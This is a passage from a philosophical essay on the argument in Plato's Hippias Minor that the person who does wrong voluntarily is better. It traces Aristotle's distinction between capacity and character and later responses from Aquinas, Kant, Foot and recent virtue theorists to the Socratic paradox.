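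Campbell's main evidence is that Aristotle also applies the rule behind Theta 2, that the same knowledge covers both opposites, to purely theoretical knowledge. In Book Gamma of the *Metaphysics*, for example, he uses it to show that whoever studies similarity must also study dissimilarity, and nobody produces anything by studying these. Aristotle also says in *On the Soul* that thought by itself doesn't set anyone in motion, and that people who know medicine don't always heal, because something else controls whether they act on what they know. In 1924, Ross similarly explained the opposite results by a desire to cure in one case and a desire to kill in the other.

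There is good evidence against Campbell's view, some of which he lists himself. Aristotle calls crafts powers because they are origins of change in something else, and he groups medicine with heat, whose exercise is plainly a change. Campbell answers that the account still counts as an origin of change because the doctor's deliberation starts from it. But if he is right, a doctor lying in bed thinking about fevers exercises her medicine as fully as one treating them. That would be odd for a productive craft, so the usual reading seems better, though Campbell is right that medical knowledge can't produce either result without desire.

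Campbell's reading doesn't support the view that a poisoner isn't really practising medicine and only uses what he learned from it, because on this reading the same is true of a doctor who cures. If exercising medicine is understanding health or disease, the doctor who rubs her patient and the doctor who opens the window are both using what they know to do something further. To call the cure an exercise of medicine and the poisoning a misuse of it, we need some other reason for preferring health.

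In a 2026 article, Frost argues that Aristotle can explain both contrary exercises of a two-way power as "no accident". This is consistent with Theta 2, where Aristotle says that the account applies to disease "accidentally", because "accident" has two senses here. The doctor understands disease "accidentally" in that she understands it indirectly, through health. But when she makes someone ill on purpose, she doesn't succeed by luck, because she worked out how to do it. The sun has no such understanding when it cools someone by opening his pores.

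### Skills that rest on practice

Not every skill involves an account. In the first book of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that experienced people know that something is so, while people with a craft also know why. Nawar observes that if two-way powers depend on having an account, experience should not be one. Yet Aristotle also says that experience is no different from craft in action, and it isn't clear whether he thinks experience works in only one direction.

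Some cases suggest that people can produce opposite results without theoretical knowledge. A cook who seasons by feel can oversalt the soup on purpose, and a flute player, whose power Aristotle says comes by practice, can play out of tune whenever she likes. Socrates' runner doesn't need a theory of running to slow down. These people can produce a bad result because they control how much or how fast they do something, as Nawar's doctor controls heat and cold. By contrast, a village healer who has learned that willow bark brings down a fever may not know how to cause one. Aristotle's account of knowledge is therefore one explanation of two-way ability, but it doesn't cover many of the examples in the *Hippias Minor*.

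Practice can also make a person very reliable at one thing while making the opposite harder to do. Native speakers are often bad at imitating foreigners' mistakes because the right forms come to them without thought. By Socrates' definition, a person with power does a thing when he wishes, but a fluent reader can hardly look at a street sign without reading it, whether he wishes to or not.

### Opposites that need further knowledge

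With some crafts it is hard to say what the opposite result would be. Nawar suggests that a builder may be good at demolishing houses, and that a flute player may put disharmony into the souls of her listeners, but he asks what we should say about the cobbler. A cobbler can deliberately make shoes that pinch, just as a runner can deliberately run a slow lap. He can also cut a good pair to pieces, but that doesn't take a cobbler's skill. Similarly, in the *Odyssey*, Penelope needs a weaver's skill to weave a shroud by day, but not to unpick it by night.

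Damage often takes less skill than repair, just as a wrong answer can take less knowledge than a right one. Anyone with a hammer can break a leg, but setting one takes training. Aristotle allows for this at the end of Metaphysics Theta 2, where he says that whoever does a thing well also does it, but someone who does it needn't do it well. Even the ability to harm people precisely doesn't bring the ability to cure them. A man may know exactly how much of a poison will kill without knowing how to save someone who has swallowed it.

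Even the doctor may need more than her account of health to cause the particular harm she wants. A body can fall short of health in countless ways, so she could know that disease is a lack of balance without knowing how to cause gout rather than a fever. She probably does know what causes gout, because she has to know the causes of a disease to prevent it, but she learned this from healing people, not from her account of health. To infect someone unnoticed, like the expert in *Republic* I, she would also have to know when the servants go to bed and which cup the victim drinks from.

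## Aristotle's reply: a virtue is not a capacity for opposites

Aristotle agrees with Socrates that a doctor's knowledge enables her both to cure and to poison, and adds that her desire or choice decides which she does. But he doesn't think justice works this way. In his notes to Plato's *Republic*, Shorey says that the argument about opposites impressed Aristotle, who answered it by distinguishing a state of character (*hexis*) from a capacity (*dunamis*). Aristotle uses this distinction in several works, and in one of them he names the dialogue he is answering.

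### What makes a man false

Chapter 29 of *Metaphysics* Delta, Aristotle's dictionary of philosophical terms, deals with "false". Aristotle says that we call a thing false if it seems to be something it isn't, as a sketch or a dream does, and that we also call accounts false, as when someone applies the definition of a circle to a triangle. A false man, in W. D. Ross's translation, is "ready at and fond of such accounts", only for their own sake, and is good at impressing them on other people. Aristotle then calls the proof in the *Hippias* misleading because it assumes that the false man is the one who can deceive, meaning the man who knows.

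Socrates had asked who is best able to give a false answer about three times seven hundred, but Aristotle defines a false person as someone who likes giving false answers. By that definition, someone good at arithmetic who has never wanted to mislead a customer isn't false, however well he could do it.

Aristotle also mentions being good at making others believe falsehoods, which Socrates ignored when he counted any false answer as a successful lie. But this is itself an ability, and if it were enough to make a man false, Aristotle would be making the mistake he criticises. In the *Topics*, he says that neither the will without the capacity nor the capacity without the will makes someone a cheat or a slanderer, which suggests that he means to require both here too.

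The words "for their own sake" are harder to defend. A merchant who overcharges lies for the money, and most people would still call him a liar. Perhaps Aristotle would call him unjust instead, since in Book IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he treats honesty in agreements as a matter of justice.

Aristotle's definition restores the contrast that Hippias cared about. In Book 13 of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus lies to the disguised Athena soon after he lands on Ithaca, and she teases him for loving deceit even in his own country. Hippias could have cited this passage to argue that Odysseus is false in Aristotle's sense and that Achilles, who hates deceivers, is not.

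### The man who limps on purpose

Aristotle also attacks the assumption that a man who is willingly bad is better than one who is unwillingly bad. He calls it a false result of induction, which draws a general rule from examples, and he objects to the example of limping. Hippias had agreed that he would rather have feet that limp voluntarily than involuntarily. Aristotle replies that by "limping" Plato means "mimicking a limp", and that a man who was willingly lame would presumably be worse.

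Socrates' example of limping shows only that it is better to act lame than to be lame. An actor who plays a lame beggar walks home normally after the performance, so his legs are better than those of a man who can't help limping. But a conscript who cuts a tendon in his foot to escape the army is lame willingly, and his legs are no better than those of a man lamed in an accident.

Aristotle's objection needs some adjustment to fit the runner, who isn't pretending when he takes 90 seconds over a lap. But a runner who dawdles isn't a slow runner, just as the actor isn't lame. Both men run or walk badly although their bodies are sound. To extend the examples to justice, Socrates would need a man of sound character who does an unjust act. An official who accepts a bribe to trap the person offering it might be such a man. An executor who cheats an heir because he wants her money isn't pretending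 to be greedy, so he is more like the conscript.

It is less clear why a willingly lame man should be worse than an unwillingly lame one, since their legs may be equally bad. Aristotle seems to have moved from judging legs to judging men. The shift makes no difference in the case of character, because wanting to cheat people is already part of having a bad character.

### What comes from a just character

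Aristotle begins Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics* with what he takes everyone to mean by justice, which is a state of character that inclines people towards just actions, leads them to perform such actions, and gives them a wish for what is just. He then says that one science or capacity covers contrary objects, whereas a state that is one of two contraries doesn't produce the contrary results. Health, for example, makes us do only healthy things, and we say that a man walks healthily when he walks as a healthy man would.

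Comparing medicine with health clarifies Aristotle's point. Medicine is knowledge about bodies, which a doctor can use to make someone ill, whereas health isn't knowledge and doesn't make anyone limp. The actor needs sound legs to mimic a limp convincingly night after night, but his limp isn't a healthy walk. In Book VI, Aristotle says that wisdom produces happiness in the way that health, not medicine, produces health. His view of justice is therefore closer to Socrates' remark to Polemarchus that heat cannot chill things than to his remark about guardians.

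In Book 5, chapter 9, Aristotle reports the objection that a just man is no less able to act unjustly than an unjust man, and indeed more able. He could sleep with someone else's wife or wound a neighbour, and a brave man could throw away his shield and run. Aristotle doesn't dispute this, but he holds that doing these things is only incidentally acting unjustly or as a coward. To act unjustly in the full sense, a man has to do them from a certain state of character. Similarly, practising medicine is not just cutting or giving drugs, but doing so in a certain way.

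Aristotle argues that being just is not easy, though people suppose it is because they can choose whether to act unjustly. Delivering a bribe is easy, he says, but delivering it as the result of a certain state of character is neither easy nor in our power. An honest man who is able to hand over a bribe still can't become corrupt at will.

If this is right, the two-way claim is true of the just man's hands, his money and his knowledge of his neighbour's habits. Unjust men can have all of these too, so none of them makes him just. Aristotle still thinks that justice requires a great deal of knowledge. Anyone can easily learn that honey, wine and surgery are good for health, but only a physician knows how, to whom and when to give them. Aristotle considers knowing how to act and distribute things justly an even greater achievement.

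Aristotle's own vocabulary raises a difficulty, because in Book VI he calls craft a *hexis* too. He defines it as a reasoned state of capacity to make things and opposes it to lack of craft, in which the reasoning is false. If craft is one of two contrary states, the rule about health implies that it can produce only skilful results. That may be right, since a clever poisoning involves true reasoning as much as a cure does. But then Aristotle can't separate medicine from justice merely by calling one a capacity and the other a state. The important difference is that the just man wishes for what is just, whereas Aristotle's definition of craft doesn't mention what the craftsman wishes.

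### Why nobody can misuse his own virtue

The wish also explains a claim Aristotle makes about public speaking in the *Rhetoric*. He thinks orators are right to learn to argue both sides of a question, so that they can see the facts clearly and refute unfair opponents. Someone might object that an unjust speaker could do great harm with this power. Aristotle answers that the same is true of every good thing except virtue, and above all of the most useful, such as strength, health, wealth and generalship.

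Health is on this list, although in the *Ethics* he says that it leads only to healthy acts. Both statements can be true. A burglar with good lungs who runs from the watchman runs as a healthy man does, but he is also misusing his health. He can do so because being healthy doesn't include wanting anything in particular. Justice does include a wish for what is just, so a man who set out to use his justice to cheat people would no longer be just.

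In some apparent exceptions, a person misuses a reputation for virtue or someone else's virtue, rather than his own virtue. Glaucus, the Spartan in Herodotus, obtained the deposit through his reputation for justice, but he tried to keep it out of greed. A swindler can exploit someone else's honesty by persuading a trusting banker to vouch for him.

In *Topics*, his handbook for debaters, Aristotle lists mistakes people make in definitions. One is to define a thief as a man who is capable of secretly stealing other people's property. Aristotle says that "even God and the good man are capable of doing bad things", and that we call men bad because of their choice. Polemarchus could have given Socrates the same answer.

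Aquinas was uncomfortable with the remark about God. He suggested reading it as a conditional, meaning that God could do evil if he wished, although he cannot wish it. Socrates defines power similarly in the *Hippias Minor*, so on his definition even someone who never wishes to do wrong could have the power to do it.

In the *Topics*, Aristotle also argues against classing justice as a capacity. He holds that every capacity is desirable, even the capacity to do bad things, so nothing blameworthy can be a kind of capacity. Being a thief, for example, is blameworthy, so it isn't a matter of knowing how to open locks, which is useful. He adds that a capacity is desirable only for the sake of something else, so nothing we value for its own sake is a capacity either.

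Socrates would find it hard to deny that justice is valued for itself, because in *Republic* II he places it among the goods we value both for themselves and for their consequences. He could more easily question Aristotle's claim that capacities are valued only for the sake of something else, since a retired violinist may be glad that she can still play even if she never intends to play again.

The *Rhetoric* also bears on Mulhern and Weiss's disagreement over the word "false". Aristotle says that we call someone a sophist because of his purpose and a dialectician because of his ability, whereas "rhetorician" can refer to either. If the Greek *pseudês* could also refer to either, Hippias could have used it for Odysseus' character and then accepted Socrates' definition of it as an ability without noticing that its meaning had changed.

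### Deliberate mistakes and cleverness

In Book VI of the *Ethics*, Aristotle uses the comparison between deliberate and accidental mistakes to argue that practical wisdom (*phronêsis*) is a virtue and not a craft. Practical wisdom enables someone to deliberate well about how to live, and not only about health or strength. Aristotle agrees with Socrates that a craftsman, such as an archer or a doctor, who makes a mistake on purpose is better than one who can't help it. But he thinks that in the case of the virtues and practical wisdom, the person who goes wrong on purpose is worse.

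Suppose a woman asks her brother whether to marry a certain man. If the brother misjudges the man and recommends him, he has shown some lack of wisdom. If he sees that the man is cruel but recommends him anyway, because the man has promised to cancel a debt, nobody will call the brother wise just because he could have given better advice. By contrast, a cook who oversalts the soup to annoy a guest is still a good cook.

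Aristotle suggests why skill and virtue differ. Making something has an end beyond the making, such as a house or a pair of shoes, while good action is itself the end. He also notices that pleasure and pain don't distort every kind of judgement. A man who drinks too much may still know that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but he may no longer see any reason to stay sober. Aristotle adds that people forget what they have learned but cannot forget practical wisdom.

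Aristotle accepts that at least one practical ability, cleverness (*deinotês*), can serve good or bad ends. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.12 he describes it as the ability to find and carry out what leads to the goal we have set ourselves. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, but it is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. In VI.9 he says that a clever bad man will reach his goal and will in a sense have deliberated correctly, but will have got himself a great evil.

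Cleverness fits the neutrality claim, because a clever person may aim at good or bad things. It is also close to what Socrates describes in the argument about justice at the end of the *Hippias Minor*. An executor who can divide an estate exactly as he likes and hide what he has done is clever, but whether he is just depends on which division he wants.

Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but Aristotle thinks nobody can be practically wise without being good. Virtue gives us the right goal, and wisdom makes us take the right means to it. Practical reasoning starts from a view about what is best, and wickedness gives people a false one. If greed has led the executor to believe that a large house is worth more than his niece's trust, the rest of his reasoning may be faultless, but it starts from a mistake.

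Virtue in turn depends on practical wisdom. Children and animals can have a natural tendency towards courage or generosity, which Aristotle compares to a strong body that stumbles badly because it can't see. A generous boy, for example, may give his family's savings to a confidence trickster. Natural generosity becomes virtue in the strict sense only with practical wisdom. Aristotle therefore thinks Socrates was right to say that the virtues imply practical wisdom but wrong to say that they are all forms of it.

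### Whether the reply begs the question

A follower of Socrates could complain that Aristotle has assumed what he needed to prove. Hippias said at the start that people who do wrong deliberately are worse, and Aristotle sides with him in the Book VI test without further argument. The definition in Book V starts from what everyone means by justice, which includes wishing for what is just. But Socrates rejects common opinion about justice just as readily when he persuades Polemarchus that we should never harm our enemies.

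Socrates doesn't accept the conclusion of the *Hippias Minor* either, which helps Aristotle a little. Anyone who finds that conclusion unbelievable, and who agrees that crafts are capacities for opposites, has some reason to deny that justice is a craft. This won't persuade someone who accepts the conclusion, perhaps because he follows Weiss in taking "the good man" to mean the man who is good at justice.

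Aristotle has a better argument in the last book of the *Eudemian Ethics*, his other main work on ethics. Editors have had to repair the Greek text in several places, but the argument seems to be as follows.

1. People can use a thing for its natural purpose or otherwise. Someone can see with his eye normally, or squint so that he sees double.
2. Knowledge is like this. Someone who misspells a word on purpose uses his knowledge as if it were ignorance.
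3. So if the virtues are kinds of knowledge, a man could use justice as injustice, and do unjust acts as a result of being just.
4. When someone misuses one of the other kinds of knowledge, a higher kind causes the diversion.
5. No knowledge is higher than wisdom, so no knowledge could cause someone to misuse wisdom.
6. Perhaps bad appetites could divert it, as they do in a man who lacks self-control.
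7. But if bad appetites could turn wisdom into folly, good appetites should be able to turn folly into wisdom, and people would act wisely as a result of folly, which is absurd.
8. So people are wise and good at the same time.

In the opening lines, Aristotle says only that *if* it is impossible to do injustice on the basis of justice, the virtues aren't forms of knowledge. A follower of Socrates could reply that it is possible. The fourth and fifth steps are more useful. When a teacher writes "recieve" on the board for her pupils to correct, she misuses her knowledge of spelling, and she knows when and why to do so because she knows how to teach. Similarly, a doctor may poison an enemy commander because the doctor is also a general. Such misuse always serves a further purpose that comes from outside the skill. If justice, or wisdom, is the knowledge of what is worth doing all things considered,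 it already takes every purpose into account.

The seventh step is weak, because corrupting something is often easier than repairing it. For example, drink can make a man forget his geometry, but staying sober won't teach him any. Aristotle himself observes that profligacy perverts a man's medical knowledge but not his ignorance. So he hasn't ruled out that strong appetites sometimes lead a wise man astray.

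Even without the seventh step, he can ask anyone who holds that justice is knowledge whether this knowledge settles what its owner wants. If it doesn't, its owner may use it to cheat heirs, and it is only a kind of cleverness, which is not what Hippias was asking about. If it does, its owner would succeed at injustice if he tried, but will never want to. The knowledge then differs from medicine, because a doctor may want her patient dead, and we can no longer infer from the examples of archers and doctors how its owner will behave.

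Neither answer leads to the conclusion that the good man is the one who does injustice voluntarily. A follower of Socrates can still call justice knowledge by saying that this knowledge determines what its owner wants. Aristotle's reply therefore blocks the argument in the *Hippias Minor* without proving that justice isn't knowledge. To prove that, he would also have to show that someone can know what is best and want something else, which Socrates denied when he claimed that no one does wrong voluntarily.

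### Aquinas, Kant and Foot

Aquinas later kept the test of deliberate error and explained it by the difference between a product and a desire. A craft aims at the good of the things the craftsman makes, so a knife can be excellent even if the smith forged it in a murderous mood. Craft doesn't require the craftsman to want the right things, and a craftsman who goes wrong willingly deserves more praise as a craftsman than one who can't help it. Prudence, Aquinas' name for practical wisdom, requires a person to be well disposed towards the right ends. Doing wrong willingly is a failure to want those ends, so it goes more directly against prudence than an honest mistake does. For this reason, according to the course notes *Treatise on Prudence*, he counts prudence as more properly a virtue than either craft or theoretical science.

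This explains more than Aristotle's remark in Book VI, where he only notes that the two cases differ. It also lets Aquinas say where he thinks Socrates went wrong. In *Of The Difference Between Moral And Intellectual Virtues*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he says some people have thought that reason rules everything in us as a master rules a slave who has no right to rebel. If that were true, perfect reason would be enough to make someone act well, and all the virtues would belong to the intellect, as Socrates believed. Aquinas thinks reason doesn't rule our desires this way. A healthy hand moves when we decide to move it, but a frightened man's fear doesn't go away when he concludes that he is safe. Desires can follow reason or resist it, so they need virtues of their own.

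In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant says that the precepts a physician follows to cure a man and those a poisoner follows to be sure of killing him are of equal value in so far as each serves its purpose perfectly. Kant is discussing imperatives of skill, which prescribe the means to an end whether or not the end is good. He adds that parents have their children learn many skills because nobody knows which ends the children will later adopt, but often neglect to teach them which ends are worth adopting.

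Kant's remark supports the neutrality claim but not the two-way claim. He compares two sets of precepts, one for curing and one for killing, but doesn't say that a person who knows one must know the other. He also leaves out Aristotle's idea that the doctor understands disease through health.

At the beginning of the *Groundwork*, Kant goes further than the *Rhetoric*. He claims that only a good will is good without limitation, and that even courage, perseverance and self-control can become evil when the will is not good. He says a scoundrel's coolness makes him both more dangerous and more detestable. Aristotle could answer that the scoundrel lacks practical wisdom, so he has a natural steadiness and not the virtue of courage. Many readers will think this saves Aristotle's claim by changing the meaning of "courage".

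Philippa Foot (1978) takes up both issues in the title essay of her book *Virtues and Vices*. On courage, she compares virtue words with words like "poison". A poison may not act as one in a particular plant or mixture. Similarly, courage is a virtue but may not act as one when it helps a man commit murder. She can therefore say that the murderer's courage is real without admiring what he does with it.

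Foot also repairs the test of deliberate error. She finds it hard to interpret the claim that, in matters of virtue, an involuntary fault is less bad than a deliberate one, because it isn't clear what involuntary viciousness would be. She therefore asks only whether "I did it deliberately" answers an accusation. It does when a teacher accused of bad spelling has misspelled a word on the blackboard to make a point, but not when someone has acted unjustly or uncharitably. Foot infers that a virtue, unlike a skill, is not a mere capacity but must engage the will.

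Her version avoids the problems with ranking people that arose over Socrates' runners, because she doesn't have to say that the deliberate bungler is better than anyone. It also shows what was right in Socrates' argument, since "I did it deliberately" is a good answer to the accusation that someone doesn't know what justice requires. Weiss's expert in justice could give that answer, but it would clear him only of ignorance.

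### Whether a virtue is a skill

Some recent philosophers think that Aristotle drew the line between virtue and skill in the wrong place. Julia Annas argued in "Virtue as a Skill" (1995) that most ancient philosophers after Socrates, including the Stoics, accepted that virtue is a kind of skill, and that Aristotle was unusual in rejecting the idea. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) she compares becoming virtuous to learning to build or to play the piano. A learner starts by copying a teacher, but she acquires only a routine unless she understands the teacher's reasons and keeps trying to improve. Driving the same road to work every day is a routine, and so is being polite only in the ways one's parents taught.

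Annas compares virtue to skill in how people acquire it and how they think when they exercise it, and the test of deliberate error doesn't affect that comparison. She also grants that a virtuous person is committed to goodness in a way that an expert need not be. A pianist can lose interest in the piano and take up gardening, but a person who loses interest in treating people fairly has lost a virtue.

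In *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018), Matt Stichter makes the stronger claim that virtues are skills. He draws on psychologists' work on expertise and on self-regulation, which is how people set goals and stay on course to reach them. Just as a violinist improves by working on the passages she plays badly, a person can practise noticing when someone needs help, or keeping his temper with his children. Stichter, too, accepts that we judge virtuous people partly by their commitment to acting well, and that someone can have an ordinary skill without this commitment.

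Linda Zagzebski defends the distinction between virtues and skills in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996). She thinks a virtue includes a motive, and skills help people act on that motive effectively. A compassionate person wants to comfort the bereaved, and knowing what to say to them is a skill that serves her compassion. She might lack that skill, and someone else might use it to sell expensive funerals. Zagzebski adds that a virtue has a contrary, as cowardice is the contrary of courage, whereas the only opposite of a skill is the lack of it. Aristotle's definition in Book V likewise treats justice as one of two contrary states.

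The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since all three accept that a virtuous person must care about acting well. Stichter counts this commitment as part of a special kind of skill, while Zagzebski takes it as the reason a virtue isn't a skill. On both views, an undertaker who talks smoothly to widows because he wants their money has a skill but lacks the virtue of compassion. Stichter's account better explains how people become better, because people with good intentions still have to learn what to say at a funeral. Zagzebski's account gives a clearer answer to Socrates, because it separates the undertaker's ability from his motive.

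All these versions of the test assume that some people know what justice requires and deliberately do something else. Socrates doubted that such people exist. If they don't, nobody accused of injustice could truthfully answer "I did it deliberately".

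## Whether anyone does injustice on purpose

Socrates seems to hint at this doubt in the last step of his argument with Hippias, when he adds "if there be such a man" (376b). He doesn't explain the condition, and Hippias doesn't ask about it.

The condition is only four words in Greek, *eiper tis estin houtos*. According to Stefou, Hoerber thinks they should warn readers not to take the dialogue's puzzling claims seriously. The word *eiper*, "if indeed", doesn't prove that Socrates has doubts. A moment earlier he says that doing injustice voluntarily belongs to the good man, if indeed (*eiper*) the good man has a good soul, and neither speaker doubts that he does. But Hippias immediately confirms that condition, and nobody confirms the one about the voluntary wrongdoer. Socrates could have left it out without weakening his argument, so he probably had a reason for including it.

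Socrates' doubt can only be about injustice, because some runners certainly do run slowly on purpose, and he has already said that running slowly in a race is bad and disgraceful.

### Why nobody would want to be unjust

On the traditional reading, Socrates adds the condition because he believes the Socratic paradox, that no one does wrong voluntarily. The conclusion is then true and harmless, because the man it describes doesn't exist.

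Plato supports the paradox in other dialogues. In the *Meno* (77b–78b), Socrates argues that nobody wants things he knows will harm him and make him miserable, so people who pursue bad things must think they are good. In the *Gorgias* (466a–468e), he argues that people act for the sake of some good, so a tyrant who kills a man and is worse off for it has done what seemed best to him but not what he wished. To conclude that nobody does *injustice* voluntarily, Socrates also needs the premise that injustice harms the person who does it. He defends this premise in the *Crito* and the *Gorgias*, where he treats injustice as damage to the soul.

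This premise explains how justice could differ from running. A runner may run slowly on purpose to get something he wants more, such as a bribe or the chance to save his strength for a more important race. But if injustice damages a man's soul, and nothing he could gain by it is worth the damage, then someone who understood this would never have a reason to be unjust. An executor who cheats his niece knows that the money is hers, but he must wrongly think that he will be better off with it.

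Hippias would find it strange to call this theft involuntary. The involuntarily slow runner was trying to run fast and couldn't, whereas the executor gets the money he was after. The traditional reading therefore depends on a stricter sense of "voluntary" at the end of the argument than at the beginning. The runner acts voluntarily if he could have run faster, but the executor acts voluntarily only if he also knows that cheating is bad for him. Nothing in the *Hippias Minor* prepares Hippias for this change, and nobody in the dialogue says that injustice harms the unjust man, so readers have to supply that premise from elsewhere.

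### What the just man is still able to do

If there are no voluntary wrongdoers, Socrates' conclusion that they are good men may be only trivially true. If a village has no dentist, it is trivially true that every dentist there is honest, and also that every dentist there is a crook. In the same way, Hippias could say that all voluntary wrongdoers are bad men, and his claim would be as true as Socrates'.

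Socrates is presumably describing what a voluntary wrongdoer would be like if there were one. He calls such a man good because only someone with power and knowledge could do injustice at will, just as only someone good at arithmetic could be sure of giving a wrong answer. On this reading, only the just man is able to do injustice voluntarily, and he never wants to.

Readers who accept this grant that even justice is a capacity for opposites, because the just man could still rob his depositor, and would do it more competently than most thieves. He lacks only the wish, because he knows that injustice would harm him. A. E. Taylor, whom Stefou cites, held that knowledge of the good is the only knowledge that nobody can misuse.

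The condition also leaves Socrates' ranking of people unchanged. He still says that a man who did injustice voluntarily would be good because of his power and knowledge, whatever he may want. If, contrary to the paradox, someone understood justice perfectly and cheated people anyway, Hippias would think him the worst man of all. A defender of the paradox can reply that no such man exists, but this is no reason to call him good.

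### Whether Socrates already believed the paradox

Traditional interpreters assume that Socrates already believed the paradox before the conversation. In the first chapter of her dissertation, Hannan argues that the conversation instead gives him a reason to believe it.

Hannan points out that Socrates and Hippias agree on more than they realise. Both accept that in running and many other activities, the person who does badly on purpose is better than the person who can't help it. They agree that the wisest and most powerful person in a field is also the best in it, and that justice is a power, or knowledge, or both. Hannan thinks Socrates also feels the force of Hippias' remark that we are more lenient with people who do injustice involuntarily. These four claims are consistent. A conflict arises only when Socrates applies the first three to justice and concludes that the voluntary wrongdoer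 is better than the people we forgive. If no one does injustice voluntarily, he can keep all four.

The strongest evidence for Hannan's view comes from other early dialogues, in which Socrates talks as if people could do wrong voluntarily. In the *Apology* (25e–26a), he tells his accuser Meletus that he either doesn't corrupt the young or does so involuntarily, and that the law requires people to instruct involuntary wrongdoers in private, not take them to court. This implies that the courts are for voluntary wrongdoers. If he already thought there were none, he could have said so and won the point at once. In the *Crito* (49a), he asks whether one must never do wrong voluntarily. Hannan compares this to telling someone that he must never bench-press a Boeing 737, because the prohibition would be pointless if no one could do wrong voluntarily.

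Neither passage settles the matter. Scholars who think Socrates held the paradox throughout cite the same page of the *Apology*, where he argues that he wouldn't willingly make his neighbours wicked, since wicked neighbours would harm him. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith, whom Hannan discusses, suggest that a single act can be voluntary as harm to someone else and involuntary as harm to oneself. In the *Crito*, Socrates soon adds that injustice always harms the person who does it, which is the main premise behind the paradox. So he could believe that premise and still use "voluntarily" in the ordinary way when talking to a friend.

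Just before the conclusion of his argument with Hippias, Socrates says that the bad soul will do injustice involuntarily, which also counts against Hannan. The claim is hard to believe of burglars, but it would be obvious to someone who already thought that all injustice was involuntary. However, Socrates may just be treating the bad soul like the bad runner, who runs slowly because he can't do otherwise.

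Weiss takes a third view in her 2006 book *The Socratic Paradox and Its Enemies*. According to Hannan, she thinks Socrates uses the paradox as a weapon against the sophists, and that we should remain agnostic about whether he believes it. If so, he barely presses it in the *Hippias Minor*, since Hippias never notices it.

If all injustice is involuntary, as the paradox holds, then Hippias' point about forgiveness seems to imply that we should forgive everyone. Hannan answers with the example of two people who leave a restaurant without paying. One thinks she has paid, while the other knows she hasn't but doesn't know what justice requires of her. Both act involuntarily because they are ignorant, but the second is ignorant of something more serious and may deserve harsher treatment.

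Aristotle makes the same distinction in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, but he concludes that only ignorance of particular facts makes an act involuntary, and that ignorance of what one ought to do makes people bad. Plato returns to the problem in Book IX of the *Laws*, where the main speaker holds that nobody is unjust voluntarily and must then explain how lawgivers can distinguish voluntary from involuntary offences. He separates the injury someone causes, which may be voluntary or involuntary, from the injustice in that person's soul. Socrates offers Hippias nothing like this, so if he saw a solution in the paradox, he had not yet worked it out.

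### "Nor I with myself"

When Hippias rejects the conclusion, Socrates replies, "Nor I with myself", and adds that he goes astray on these matters and never holds the same opinion. If the condition made the conclusion harmless, Socrates should have been able to accept it. A defender of the traditional reading could say that he can't because he believes good men never do injustice, but that would be a settled opinion, and he says he doesn't have one.

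Gregory Vlastos, in *Socrates: Ironist and Moral Philosopher* (1991), thinks Socrates is honestly perplexed. In a passage that Stefou quotes, Vlastos sees no reason to believe that Plato had found the source of the trouble when he wrote the dialogue. Plato would have had to separate being better in skill from being better in character, and Vlastos thinks that this had to wait for Aristotle. This reading has the advantage of simplicity, since Socrates describes his confusion twice, in the middle of the dialogue and at the end.

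But Plato himself made Hippias limit his answers to running or archery, so Plato had noticed at least part of the difference, even if he didn't know what to make of it. On Vlastos's reading, it is also something of a coincidence that Socrates expresses a doubt exactly where most readers want to reject the argument.

Rusty Jones and Ravi Sharma defend a bolder view in "The Wandering Hero of the *Hippias Minor*" (2017). As Hannan summarises it, Socrates really believes that the voluntary wrongdoer is better, and he goes astray only because he lacks a theory that would let him dismiss Hippias' objections. Jones and Sharma find that theory in other dialogues, where Socrates holds that nobody can advance his own interests by acting unjustly. An expert in justice would know this, so Socrates could call her better for being able to do injustice without implying that she would ever do any.

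In the *Crito* (44d), when Crito complains that ordinary people can do the greatest evils, Socrates wishes that they could, since they would then also be able to do the greatest good. As it is, he says, they act haphazardly. He is talking to an old friend, not trying to defeat a sophist, and he still considers the power to do great evil a sign of something valuable.

Jones and Sharma have more trouble with the speech in which Socrates compares this opinion to a disease (372d–e). On their reading, he would be sincere about the opinion and joking about the disease. That is possible, since some of the speech is teasing, but Socrates also says that the opposite opinion sometimes seems true to him. Jones and Sharma think he is merely unwilling to dismiss common practice without a theory. Hannan replies that someone who is really drawn to both sides should want to keep what is right in each. Sharma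 revises his view in his 2025 edition, suggesting that Socrates never thinks his own opinion wrong and is sometimes unsure only because it clashes with ordinary usage.

Hannan bases much of her case on *planê*, the Greek word for going astray, which she translates as "wavering". It is the last word of the dialogue, and Socrates describes himself this way only here and once in the *Hippias Major*. She contrasts the ending with dialogues such as the *Euthyphro*, where each proposed definition fails and the speakers have to start again. Hippias and Socrates end up with several claims that all still seem true, so they need a way to reconcile them.

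This explains "Nor I with myself" better than the traditional reading does, because Socrates can be drawn to a conclusion without knowing how to accept it. But if the paradox is his solution, it is odd that he still wavers after mentioning it. Hannan answers that Socrates doesn't yet know why the paradox should be true. That may well be so, but the only sign of it at the end of the dialogue is the four-word condition.

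### Whether the argument is meant to fail

Several later scholars agree with Weiss that the dialogue's arguments are valid. Hannan counts Paul Carelli's "Power and Character in Plato's *Hippias Minor*" (2016) among the works that treat the argument about voluntary wrongdoers as valid without taking Socrates to endorse it. She says most scholars in this group read it as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits a premise by drawing an unacceptable conclusion. The obvious premise to reject would be that justice is a power, or knowledge, or both. A reader who rejects it can say, as Aristotle later did, that justice is a matter of character.

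The traditional reading doesn't combine well with a *reductio*. If the conclusion is true because nobody does injustice voluntarily, it isn't absurd and so can't discredit the premises. A defender of the *reductio* can reply that the conclusion is absurd for Hippias, who believes the courts are full of voluntary wrongdoers and would have to say that the laws reserve their harshest penalties for good men. This is a strong point against Hippias, but it doesn't explain why Socrates says he can't agree with himself. Socrates himself also proposes the premise about justice, and says that justice must be one or the other. Hannan thinks that if Plato had wanted to refute this premise, he would more naturally have given it to Hippias.

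### What would stop the good man

If the just man can do injustice but never does, readers of the dialogue have to explain what stops him. Stefou answers that the just man doesn't wish to do injustice, because knowing what benefits and harms the soul produces only a wish for good things. On this reading, the dialogue is consistent with the paradox and reaches a definite result.

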